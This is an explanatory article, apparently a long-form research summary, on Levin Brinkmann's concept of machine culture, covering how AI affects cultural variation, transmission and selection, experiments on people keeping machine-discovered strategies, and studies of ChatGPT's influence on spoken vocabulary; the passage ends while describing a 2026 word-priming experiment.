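# Levin Brinkmann on machine culture and AI's role in cultural evolution

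## Who is Levin Brinkmann, and what does he mean by machine culture?

Levin Brinkmann is a research scientist at the Center for Humans and Machines, part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. He studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human culture, meaning the words, techniques, beliefs and habits that people pick up from one another. He is first author of *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), an article that gave the subject a name and defined machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines". This broad definition includes a game opening that a program invented and players then adopted, as well as an old song that reaches a new listener because a streaming service suggested it.

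Brinkmann earned a master's degree in physics at Göttingen in 2014 and then, according to an older staff page of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, worked for several years as a data scientist in fashion and advertising. At a fashion startup he built an AI assistant for professional stylists, and the profile *Levin Brinkmann* at Harvard's metaLAB traces his interest in human–machine culture to that job. He later joined the Berlin center and earned a doctorate in computational social science (the use of large data sets and computer models to study social life) at the Technical University of Berlin, according to the Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Levin Brinkmann*. Most of his work is experimental. In an interview with Empirica, a project that makes software for online group experiments, he said that controlled virtual experiments would "remain the gold standard" for research on people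 and AI, though his group also works with data from outside the lab.

Iyad Rahwan directs the center. The podcast page *The rise of machine culture* (2024) from the Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute introduces him as equal parts computer scientist and artist, and some of the center's projects also combine science and art. For Halloween 2024, Brinkmann, Rahwan and their colleagues opened Spook the Machine, a website where visitors made pictures to frighten AI characters. Each character had a phobia, such as losing its data or growing attached to humans. The website was a game and an art project that also produced data on how a machine's taste shapes what people make.

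### Culture as something that evolves

The 2023 article takes its structure from the study of cultural evolution, a field that treats changes in culture somewhat as biologists treat changes in species. The field's unit is the cultural trait, such as a word, a technique, a belief or a way of playing a game. Variation means that different people carry different traits. Transmission happens when people acquire traits by watching others, being taught or studying what others have made, and something is often lost along the way. Selection means that some traits spread more widely than others because they are useful, popular or fit well with existing habits. Chance also plays a part, since a village can lose a craft because its only potter died before teaching anyone.

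Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate the three processes with Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder arrived from China, adding a new cultural trait that changed warfare (variation). Gutenberg's printing press changed how ideas passed between people (transmission). The Renaissance revived a taste for classical art and values, so people began to prefer different traits (selection). The researchers argue that a culture changes fast when such large shifts coincide. They apply this to AI, arguing that intelligent machines are altering all three processes at once.

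Researchers still disagree about how far to take the comparison between culture and genes, but the machine culture framework relies only on the claim that culture varies, spreads and undergoes selection.

In the abstract of a conference talk, *Machine culture*, Brinkmann (2024) gives a reason why an AI system should matter more than any other tool. Machine intelligence differs from human intelligence in its structure, how it learns and its limits on computation, so a machine that finds, stores or selects cultural traits will tend to favour different ones than a person would.

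### Variation: where new traits come from

Machines can add to the stock of traits by at least three routes.

One is learning from a blank slate. People who want to get good at something nearly always start from what others know, because no one lives long enough to work it all out alone. This saves time but keeps each generation close to what the previous one did. A program that learns by trial and error can start without that knowledge. AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without any human games to copy, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Brinkmann and colleagues compare this with Thomas Edison, who tested over 6,000 materials for the filament of his light bulb, an enormous effort by human standards. Such a program may find "culturally alien" traits, which no human tradition was heading towards.

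A second route is to use models too complex for a person to build or hold in mind. Everyone who searches for a solution uses some model of the world to decide what to try next. "Machine Culture" gives the early example of Mesoamerican skywatchers, who worked out from the sky when to plant. A neural network learns its model from data, so the model can be far more intricate than one a person would write down. AlphaFold, which learned to predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins this way, outdid decades of work by scientists and tens of thousands of volunteers.

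The third route is recombination. In 2021 OpenAI's image generator DALL·E drew an avocado-shaped armchair on request. Both parts were familiar, but much human invention also consists of joining old parts, and a system trained on material from many languages and disciplines can join parts that no single person would have met together. These systems also let people without drawing skills try out visual ideas. Brinkmann and his coauthors leave open whether this would bring more people into creative work or push people out of it.

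Parts of this discussion are now out of date. In 2023, "Machine Culture" described it as still debated whether machines could produce anything relevant beyond the boundaries of human culture. It set AlphaGo "in stark contrast" to language models, which it described as mainly reproducing what humans had written. That contrast no longer holds, because developers now train language models by trial and error as well, and such models produce new mathematical results. The avocado chair, which the article already called an early stage, is also outdated. This progress strengthens the framework, since it makes machines a larger source of variation than the article could show at the time. Whether people adopt what machines find is a separate question.

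### Transmission: machines as stores and teachers

Writing let people keep knowledge they would have forgotten, but a book can't answer a reader's questions. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hold a great deal of written culture, and they can also explain it, adapt it to a learner and respond when the learner is stuck. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore describe them as both a store of knowledge and a teacher. Spoken teaching usually passes on a skill more faithfully than watching alone, so they expect less to be lost as knowledge is passed on. They point to attempts to revive dying languages with language technology.

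An LLM picks up prejudices from the human text it learns from, such as the assumption that nurses are women and doctors are men, and it can introduce them into any text it edits. It also does worse with languages and communities that have little training text. When people from these communities use a chatbot to polish their writing, the result may be smoother but less local, and if enough people do this, local forms become less common. Brinkmann and his coauthors note that LLMs could also help preserve diversity if developers choose the training data carefully.

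Their strangest suggestion about transmission is that machines could reduce scientists' need for theories. A theory compresses information by giving a rule that is shorter than the full list of facts. Nobody can memorise every observed position of every planet, but a student can learn a law of motion and recover the positions from it. On this view, scientists need theories partly because people can learn only a limited amount, and machines can take in much more. If a machine can learn from the raw data and predict well, scientists have less need to compress the data into a theory before passing them on. Brinkmann and his co-authors suggest that, with AlphaFold available, researchers might put more effort into collecting known protein structures for the next model and less into refining theories of how atoms interact. They add that theories would still matter for human understanding. One conjectured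 case is thin support for so large a claim, but the mechanism is clear enough to test, for example by checking whether fields with strong predictive models go on to publish fewer theories.

### Selection: who decides what spreads

Selection takes place at three levels in the framework, and the most familiar has machines choosing what people learn and from whom.

People have never copied at random. They copy the successful, the prestigious, those who resemble them, or simply the majority. Recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products and people to follow, automate several of these habits. Ranking by popularity is a mechanical version of copying the majority. Collaborative filtering, a common technique, is closer to copying people like oneself, and a toy case shows how it works. Suppose three users of a shop have liked the following items:

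| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Album | Novel | Cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Carla | | | yes | | yes |

To suggest something new to Ana, the system counts how many likes she shares with each other user. She shares three with Ben and one with Carla. The system then scores each item Ana hasn't seen by adding up the overlaps of the people who liked it. The novel scores three and the cookbook one, so Ana gets the novel. The program contains no information about novels, or about why someone who likes those films should like that book. Ana has never heard of Ben, but the recommendation is based on his taste. In the terms of cultural evolution, the system has chosen a person for her to learn from.

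If four more users just like Carla join, the cookbook's score rises to five and overtakes the novel, although none of its fans has much in common with Ana. Popularity therefore still affects recommendations in this simple version. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a similar tendency in a real system that recommends people. The "who to follow" feature of X, formerly Twitter, disproportionately benefited the users who were already the most popular. Such suggestions change the social network itself, and therefore the routes by which traits later spread.

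The system favours whatever serves its owner's goal, which is usually engagement, because engagement earns money. Material that provokes moral outrage, fear or disgust holds attention, so it tends to do well, and people who make content notice and supply more of it. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han, Leibo and colleagues, including Rahwan, call the algorithms "powerful cultural gatekeepers" but list the trade-off between engagement and diversity as an open question. The algorithms' influence should be judged with caution, because researchers studying "filter bubbles" first treated the algorithm as the decisive force but later gave more weight to users' own choices. A recommender learns from users' clicks, and its recommendations influence what they click, so it is hard to say whether the recommender or its users did the selecting.

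Spook the Machine avoids part of this difficulty because the researchers chose what the machines rewarded. Rahwan described the idea at the launch, in the Max Planck Society's *Can we scare AI?* People normally decide what is interesting in culture, so he asked, "What happens when machines decide what is interesting or creative?" In *Spook the Machine*, Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues (2026) report that 832 participants made 15,719 images for 89 machines over 18 days. Some machines rewarded only scariness, and others rewarded scariness plus novelty. Each successful image went into a public gallery, where later visitors could learn from it. When only scariness was rewarded, people increasingly repeated what had already worked, while the reward for novelty kept the group exploring. The machines' collections also developed differently from one another, even when two machines shared a phobia.

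This is decent evidence that a machine's selection rule can steer what a crowd produces. But the participants were volunteers who had found a Halloween game through the press or the website Hacker News, and an AI model judged what was scary, so we can learn little from the result about whether the art was any good.

At the next level, the direction reverses and people select machines. They choose chatbots for their price, usefulness or tone, and developers train models on human ratings of their answers. The article's examples are now dated. In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA drew attention for being small and cheap to run, and ChatGPT stood out for being easy to use. But the mechanism still applies. If people prefer machines that please them, those machines will spread, whether or not they are accurate.

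The last level is competition between people and machines for the same work. Machines may take over tasks where speed and cost matter most, while people may still prefer other people for the rest. The authors observe that cars did not end running as a sport, and that a well-written kind message may lose its value once the recipient learns a machine wrote it, because part of the comfort comes from knowing that someone made the effort. *Concept 3*, a page from the Berlin center at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, makes a bolder prediction, that progress will be shaped by competition between mixed groups of humans and machines. The page gives no evidence for this, and it reads best as a statement of what the center wants to study.

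### A way of sorting, or a theory that predicts?

*Machine culture* appeared in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* as a Perspective, a type of article that argues for a view and reports no new experiment. It has 15 authors, from fields that include economics, psychology, sociology, human evolutionary biology and computer science. In the manuscript, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues credit the article's conception to Brinkmann and Rahwan, and disclose that the chatbot model GPT-4 wrote the conclusion from its own summary of the text, with minimal editing. This was a joke that also illustrated the article's subject, culture made by machines. The closing call for "harmonious co-creation" is therefore no guide to what the 15 authors think, and their argument has to be judged on the body of the text.

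The central table of that text lists 14 machine capabilities, each with a possible effect on culture, and its heading rightly calls them "tentative conjectures". Three entries name opposite outcomes, so no observation could count against them: machines may facilitate human creativity or crowd it out, amplify biases or mitigate them, and inhibit chance encounters or enhance them. Other entries predict a single outcome, such as more faithful transmission of documented knowledge, but give no amounts, dates or conditions.

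The categories also overlap. The article's examples present recommender systems as a change to the routes of transmission, while its framework treats them mainly as a form of selection. Printing fits both categories too, since it spread texts and printers chose which ones to print. Brinkmann and colleagues concede that the three properties need not come from distinct processes. That is a fair defence of using them as a checklist, but it weakens the main claim that AI is special because it affects all three, since a generous enough reader could argue the same for printing.

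So the 2023 framework mainly sorts examples. This is still useful, because it lets us compare a Go program, a chatbot and a playlist and shows which questions to ask of each. A rival account sorts them differently. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, more like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than like intelligent agents. The two accounts mostly agree about transmission but differ over variation. A printing press does not write books, so the comparison with printing applies less as machines originate more.

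Researchers get predictions from the idea of machine culture by adding conditions to it. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on language, borrows the idea of machine-made variation and tries to specify how to tell change caused by machines from change that would have happened anyway. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) do something similar for problem-solving in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*. They propose that a machine's discovery will last among people only if people would rarely find it unaided, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. Unlike most of the 2023 table, this claim could be proved false.

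It also changes the assessment of AlphaFold, which in 2023 was one of the framework's prime examples of machines widening what culture can reach. According to the 2026 paper, AlphaFold fails the test of learnability because biologists use its predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from them about how proteins fold.

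## Do people keep and pass on strategies that machines discover?

The best-known machine discovery is a move in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it in March 2016, as the 37th move of its second game against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. By AlphaGo's estimate, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that machines have and people lack.

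A surprising move changes culture only if people adopt it. Go is well suited to studying this because professionals have recorded their games for centuries.

### Go after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move's chance of winning with that of the move KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose in the same position. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

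Players had apparently learned something more general than a list of the program's moves. When Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's, they found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though nearly every game has departed from all recorded sequences by that stage.

Shin and colleagues propose that AI helped by making play more novel, but this explanation has weaker support. Although players departed from known sequences earlier than before, a game's first new move was still about 0.09 points worse than other moves, compared with about 0.61 points worse before AI. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

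Over a longer period, the change in openings looks small. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its level before AlphaGo, and the main families of openings stayed the same. Players could still have improved, since programs that taught themselves Go favoured many openings humans already used. Players probably learned from AI about the moves after the first two.

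Professional Go players began to play more like Go programs around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They found that professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did, which brings their play closer to that of the programs. The trend peaked between 2016 and 2019. The researchers link its start to earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but their only evidence is that the dates match.

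The best evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from a study of Go players in the Korean army, described in the review *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024). These players had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Even so, we can't determine from the Go records what makes a machine's discovery last. Professionals train with the software every day, so a player who uses a machine's idea may have learned it from a colleague or directly from the software. We also can't compare this history with one in which AlphaGo never existed. To find out whether people can keep and pass on a discovery by themselves, researchers have to study what people do after the machine is taken away.

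### The 2022 experiment: a gain that faded

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) did this with a route-finding game in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Players saw a network of six nodes joined by arrows, and they gained 20 or 140 points or lost 20 or 100 for each arrow they followed. Each player watched an animation of the previous player's route, then had 15 seconds to enter a route of eight moves on the same network. Eight players in a row formed a chain. The 177 participants each played up to 80 rounds and filled 1,600 chains, two for each of 800 networks. One chain in each pair was all human, and in the other an algorithm was the second player.

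The researchers designed the algorithm around a known human weakness. When a route starts with a large loss, people tend to stop considering what lies beyond it. The researchers' model assumes that a player ignores some share of future points, called γ, and that this share differs after a large loss:

value of a move = points now + (1 − γ) × value of the best next move

In a pilot study, people played as if γ were 0.45 after a loss of 100 and 0.20 otherwise. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite bias, with 0.05 after a large loss and 0.50 otherwise. Here is how the two would judge a choice with two moves left:

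| Route | True total | Value to a human | Value to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 100, then gain 140 | 40 | −100 + 0.55 × 140 = −23 | −100 + 0.95 × 140 = 33 |
| Lose 20, then gain 20 | 0 | −20 + 0.80 × 20 = −4 | −20 + 0.50 × 20 = −10 |

The human tends to take the second route, and the algorithm tends to take the first, which is better. The researchers tuned the algorithm to play about as well as a person in general but to make different mistakes. They also chose half of the networks so that avoiding large losses would lead to a worse result.

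On those networks, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected from the human-only chains. By comparison, ordinary copying improved scores by only about 4 points from one player to the next. The second person after the algorithm gained about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, and later players gained nothing.

Brinkmann and colleagues then looked at what the person after the algorithm had copied. When two routes earned the same reward, people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's route than from a human's. This was probably because the algorithm's routes had more large losses, since people also copied less from such routes in the all-human chains. Distrust of machines can't explain the difference, because nobody told participants which routes came from an algorithm. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the way the gain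 disappeared.

If each player sees only one earlier solution and sometimes fails to copy it, the chain will eventually lose any solution, however good, so the informative result is how fast the improvement faded. In the researchers' computer model, which mixed humans and algorithms throughout the chain, the improvement could last. Go professionals are closer to that case because they return to their software daily.

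### The 2026 experiment: a strategy that often stayed

The follow-up, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, gave the machines' discovery a much better chance of being kept and passed on. The details here come from the preprint by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. The main figures match those in *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the published article.

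The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. All players in later generations were human.

Players again collected points on a network, but they now made ten moves and could see only the arrows leading out of their current position. A player who always took the best visible arrow could earn 200 points per move, for a total of 2,000. The best strategy was to take three losses of 50 points first to reach a part of the network with arrows worth 400. Seven of those arrows brought the total to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. These are the highest possible scores for the two strategies, and many networks offered less.

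A person got through six networks in five minutes of practice. The machines, which learned by trial and error, got through about a thousand and found the strategy. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five randomly drawn players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which. For each of four networks, they watched their chosen player solve it, repeated the moves, tried it alone and compared the results. Nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a route didn't help.

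Of the 600 people in human-only populations, one found the best strategy unaided, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the last generation, and the other six lost it.

A population counted as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so only one of its eight members had to be skilled. Average scores better reflect how everyone else did. People in mixed populations outscored those in human-only populations by about 405 points in the second generation and 229 in the last. (The preprint gives these gaps as negative numbers because it measures how far the human-only groups fell short.) The final gap is substantial given that the machines had left four generations earlier, but it had nearly halved, partly because the mixed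 groups got worse and more because the human-only groups improved. Five generations are too few to tell whether the gap would have levelled off or closed.

The participants' own explanations suggest that many understood the strategy. After learning from another player, about 40% of people in the later generations of mixed populations described accepting losses on purpose, compared with 2% in human-only populations. One wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves". A participant who had never learned the strategy wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." The researchers didn't show these explanations to later players, so people worked out the principle from watching and practising. Three people coded the explanations without knowing which group each writer belonged to.

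### What a discovery needs in order to last

The three conditions that Brinkmann and colleagues propose (hard to find unaided, learnable and visibly better) correspond to variation, transmission and selection.

Whether a strategy survives depends on its being learnable and visibly better. The first condition, that it be hard for people to discover, concerns how much the machine contributed, since a strategy that people find easily can also last. The institute's press release obscures this distinction by listing all three conditions and adding, "Only then can it spread within a community".

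The experiment compared populations with and without machines in a task where all three conditions held, so it did not test the conditions separately. The researchers varied them in a simulation, which also had five generations of eight players. Simulated machines were 1,000 times as likely as simulated humans to discover the best strategy. The researchers changed how hard the strategy was to find and to pass on, and whether learners chose the best performer they saw or someone at random.

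Machines brought a lasting benefit only when humans would almost never find the strategy, machines would, and learners could copy it fairly reliably. The benefit almost disappeared when learners chose at random whom to copy. Arithmetic from the experiment's design shows why. If one player in eight knows the strategy and each learner sees five of the eight, a learner has a 5 in 8 chance of seeing the expert. About five of the next eight players will then learn from the expert if they choose the top scorer, but only about one will if they choose at random. With only one such learner, a single failed attempt at copying can end the tradition.

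The simulation makes the conditions more precise by giving a sense of how much copying error a population can tolerate, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment. The simulated players follow rules that the researchers wrote, and a strategy that can't be copied is bound to vanish under those rules.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

It is tempting to read the two studies as before and after, with the three conditions explaining the change. But the researchers changed many things at once:

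| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people learned from | The previous player | A player they chose from five, after seeing scores |
| Practice | One short animation per network | Watching, repeating and trying alone, with feedback |
| What they could pass on | A route through one network | A rule that worked on new networks |
| What players saw | The whole network | Only the next possible moves |
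| Machines | One, about as good as a person | Three, using the best strategy |

Any of these could explain some of the difference. The simulation makes the choice of whom to learn from a strong candidate, but better practice or a simpler rule might have been enough. Separating them would take an experiment that keeps the 2026 task and removes one advantage at a time, for example by assigning people a random player to learn from.

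The researchers also adjusted the 2026 task over ten rounds of pilot studies until it gave the outcome they needed. In the first round, people failed to find the best strategy and couldn't repeat it even when shown. In the second, only 4 of 10 could reproduce it after explicit written instructions. In round five, some people found the strategy without help in a simpler version of the task, which the researchers counted as a failure. They later hid the unexplored parts of the network, removed links that tempted players back to the start, and dropped the roughly 9% of networks where taking losses gave no advantage. In the final round, 9 of 20 people copied the strategy without error.

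Brinkmann and colleagues report the pilots openly and registered their predictions before the main experiment. But the task was built to allow machine discoveries to last, so the result of nine populations out of 15 doesn't measure how often they last in general. The experiment shows that they can, and the pilots suggest that the range of conditions is narrow. The researchers write that this may be so, though they expect larger populations, teaching and explanations from machines to widen the range. They also limit their claim mainly to problems where people run out of time to explore but machines can explore easily. And they warn that people may have good reasons, such as ethical ones, for leaving some strategies untried.

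### Discoveries people use without learning them

AlphaFold is Brinkmann and colleagues' main example of a discovery that people have not absorbed. It easily meets two of the conditions but falls short on learning. On their account, if biologists lost AlphaFold, they would lose the ability to predict protein structures so well. Go players, by contrast, gained new intuitions about good play from AlphaGo, and grandmasters needed only a few examples to learn to apply ideas that Schut and colleagues had extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

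The preprint calls AlphaFold's discovery "unlearnable", which is too strong. The researchers did not test what biologists have learned from it, and they write that its discoveries have not "(yet)" become human intuitions. Chess players needed Schut's team to extract AlphaZero's ideas before learning them, and someone may do the same for protein folding.

A mathematical result from 2026 falls somewhere in between. According to IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, an Anthropic employee used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials has as many outputs as inputs and passes a certain test based on its derivatives, another polynomial function can undo it. One function that passes the test but can't be undone in this way is enough to disprove the conjecture.

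The following is an inference from the three conditions, not Brinkmann's own claim. The result was clearly hard to discover, since mathematicians had tried for decades, and its value is easy to see, because they can check a counterexample by calculation. They can also learn the fact and teach it. But a counterexample is more like the solution to one network than the rule that solved them all. For the discovery to spread as the losing-first strategy did, mathematicians would have to work out why the counterexample exists and use that idea on other problems without the machine.

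## Are chatbots changing the way people speak?

The players in the 2026 experiment chose a successful machine to copy. People pick up words with much less thought, so their vocabulary may reveal a chatbot influence that nobody chose.

Researchers first saw such an influence in writing. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, scientific papers contained many more of the words it overuses, above all "delve". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors ran at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts through a language model. But an author may have pasted "delve" straight from a chatbot, whereas a speaker in an unscripted conversation has to come up with the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*.

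Brinkmann shares first authorship with Hiromu Yakura and Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez. The idea came from Yakura, who noticed he was saying "delve" more often about a year after ChatGPT came out, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*.

The first version of the study, from September 2024, used about 300,000 academic talks on YouTube. Academics were a sensible place to start because ChatGPT had already changed their writing, but many lecturers read from scripts that ChatGPT may have helped write. The 2025 version added podcasts. The 2026 version relies mainly on podcasts, follows them to April 2026 and adds an experiment. The numbers below come from the 2026 version unless otherwise noted.

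### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

To find unscripted talk, the researchers first kept podcast episodes in which at least two people took at least four turns in the middle ten minutes. Three assistants then rated 399 episodes, listening for fillers, repetitions and self-corrections, which people rarely produce when they read aloud. The researchers trained a program on these ratings and used it to filter the rest, which left 824,634 episodes. The program was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted talk remains.

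They also transcribed everything with the same software, because YouTube's own transcripts showed a suspicious jump in "um" around May 2020, probably when YouTube changed its system. They used a language model to discard irrelevant meanings, such as the name Taylor Swift when counting "swift".

Next they needed a list of words that ChatGPT favours. They asked several GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, to polish scientific abstracts written by people, and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after:

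GPT score = ln(odds of the word after editing) − ln(odds of the word before editing)

Suppose a word appears in 1 of 1,000 original abstracts and in 50 of 1,000 edited ones. Its odds rise about 53-fold, from 1:999 to 50:950, so its score is ln 53, or about 4. "Delve" had the highest score, just above 4. The analysis of science and technology podcasts covered 3,535 words, and the researchers treated the top 1%, 36 words, as the ones ChatGPT most favours.

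A rise in these words after 2022 would prove little by itself, because word use changes for many reasons. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, a method economists developed to estimate what would have happened to a place without some policy. Here it estimates how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. From words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid, the researchers picked the 100 whose use had most resembled that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release, then combined them in the proportions that matched it best. The mixture for "delve" was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and small amounts of six other words. Its use after the release serves as the forecast, and the difference between that forecast and the actual use of "delve" is the estimated effect.

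The 2026 version deliberately excludes the 20 words closest in meaning to the target word from its controls. The 2025 version drew its controls from words close in meaning, which is how Scientific American described them. But if people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes rarer, and a control containing it would exaggerate the effect.

The forecast for "delve" relies partly on "dose", a word that was probably common during the pandemic. The researchers found that "vaccine" and "virus" were becoming less common in these podcasts when ChatGPT arrived. If "dose" was too, the forecast would be too low. The researchers tried four variations of the method, including a much smaller pool of words and a different way of weighting them, and the gap between the forecast and actual use remained each time.

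To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the procedure for each of the 100 control words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it. Relative to how well the forecast had fitted before, no control word departed from its forecast as sharply as "delve" did. This gives a p-value of 1 in 101, or 0.010, the lowest the test allows.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

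| Podcast category | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| All categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology podcasts. The results are borderline for business and could be due to chance for education, and sports podcasts show no rise. The rise in science and technology stays about the same without the ten shows that used "delve" most, so a few enthusiasts don't explain it.

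Of the 36 favoured words, 28 rose relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. On average, their yearly growth was about 7% faster than before, which was more than twice what chance would produce but much less than the rise of "delve" suggests. The words that GPT models most underuse did not become rarer in speech, so ChatGPT seems to have led people to use some words more without leading them to use others less.

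These estimates are lower than the earlier ones. In the 2025 version, many of the top words in academic talks grew by 25% to 50% a year. Yakura told the German newspaper Die Zeit, in an interview carried by Worldcrunch, that use of "delve" had increased by 50% every year and that even religious podcasts now used it far more. But the 2025 version found no significant effect in religious podcasts (p = 0.29), and use of "delve" has since declined.

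By early 2026, people were saying "delve" less than the control predicted, although the difference is statistically borderline across all categories together and not significant in any single one. The control is a forecast, which becomes less reliable with time, and by then it was more than three years old. People were still saying "boast" and "meticulous" more than their controls predicted.

One explanation for the fall is that the models changed. When GPT-3.5-turbo edited one set of abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380. GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, and GPT-5 used the word slightly less than the human authors had.

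Another is embarrassment. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" began to drop out of scientific abstracts soon after people pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept becoming more common. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5 until May 2024, so the timing suggests that people were avoiding the word, at least in writing, rather than that the model had stopped using it. Yakura had suggested to Worldcrunch that people might drop such words to avoid sounding like ChatGPT. In terms of cultural evolution, that would be selection against a trait because of its origin.

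### Did ChatGPT cause the rise?

ChatGPT learned its vocabulary from people, so it may have followed a trend in human language rather than started one. "Delve" may already have been coming into fashion, and the people who rated the model's answers during training may have liked it for that reason. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) take this possibility seriously in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, because many of the words that AI overuses were becoming more common before 2022.

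The synthetic control deals with part of this objection. If a word was already rising steadily, its control rises too, and no gap opens. But the control can't rule out a fashion that sped up by itself. To check for one, Yakura and colleagues reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, all at least 18 months before the real release. None showed an upturn in the favoured words like the one after November 2022 (p = 0.034, again about as low as the test can go). A slow human trend is therefore an unlikely explanation.

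Another change in the same months could still explain the rise in words that GPT models favour, most obviously a change in what people were talking about. People on science podcasts began to talk about AI a great deal, and "GPU" and "Python" also became more common, although GPT models don't particularly favour them. The researchers reduce this problem by studying only favoured words, but one of those is "innovative", which people might say more often simply because they are discussing new technology. Some uses of "delve" in early 2024 may also have been jokes or complaints about the word, but they can't explain the wider pattern, because the average rise of the favoured words hardly changes when "delve" is excluded.

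Two independent studies of speech also found that AI-associated words became more common, but the effects were smaller or less certain. Anderson and colleagues compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. The AI-associated words rose by about 23% overall, while their synonyms barely changed. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%, although chatbots are known for using both. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but the rise was not statistically significant because it was based on roughly 30 uses before and 50 after.

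Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, looked at more than 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences. Words that ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "significant" and "crucial", became more common in the talks, though the increase was smaller than in the abstracts. We would expect this if people paste some of a chatbot's words into their writing and absorb others into their own vocabulary, but speakers may also have prepared their talks with a chatbot.

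None of these studies recorded which speakers used chatbots. Anderson and colleagues argue that to make a firm causal claim, researchers would need to follow individuals for years, recording how much AI text they encounter and how their word choice changes. Even that would be difficult because, as the linguist Emily Bender has noted (Fortune, 2025), people who never open a chatbot still read AI text in emails and online. Comparing users with non-users could therefore understate the influence of chatbots.

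### Can a chatbot put a word in someone's mouth?

In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 participants to test whether talking with a chatbot changes the words people use afterwards.

Each participant played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participant had to identify which of six pictures the chatbot was describing, then describe that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which word to use from each of nine pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", "to fix" and "to repair", or "shiny" and "glossy". The chatbot used one word of each pair with half of the participants and the other word with the rest, so any natural preference for "cup" would cancel out.

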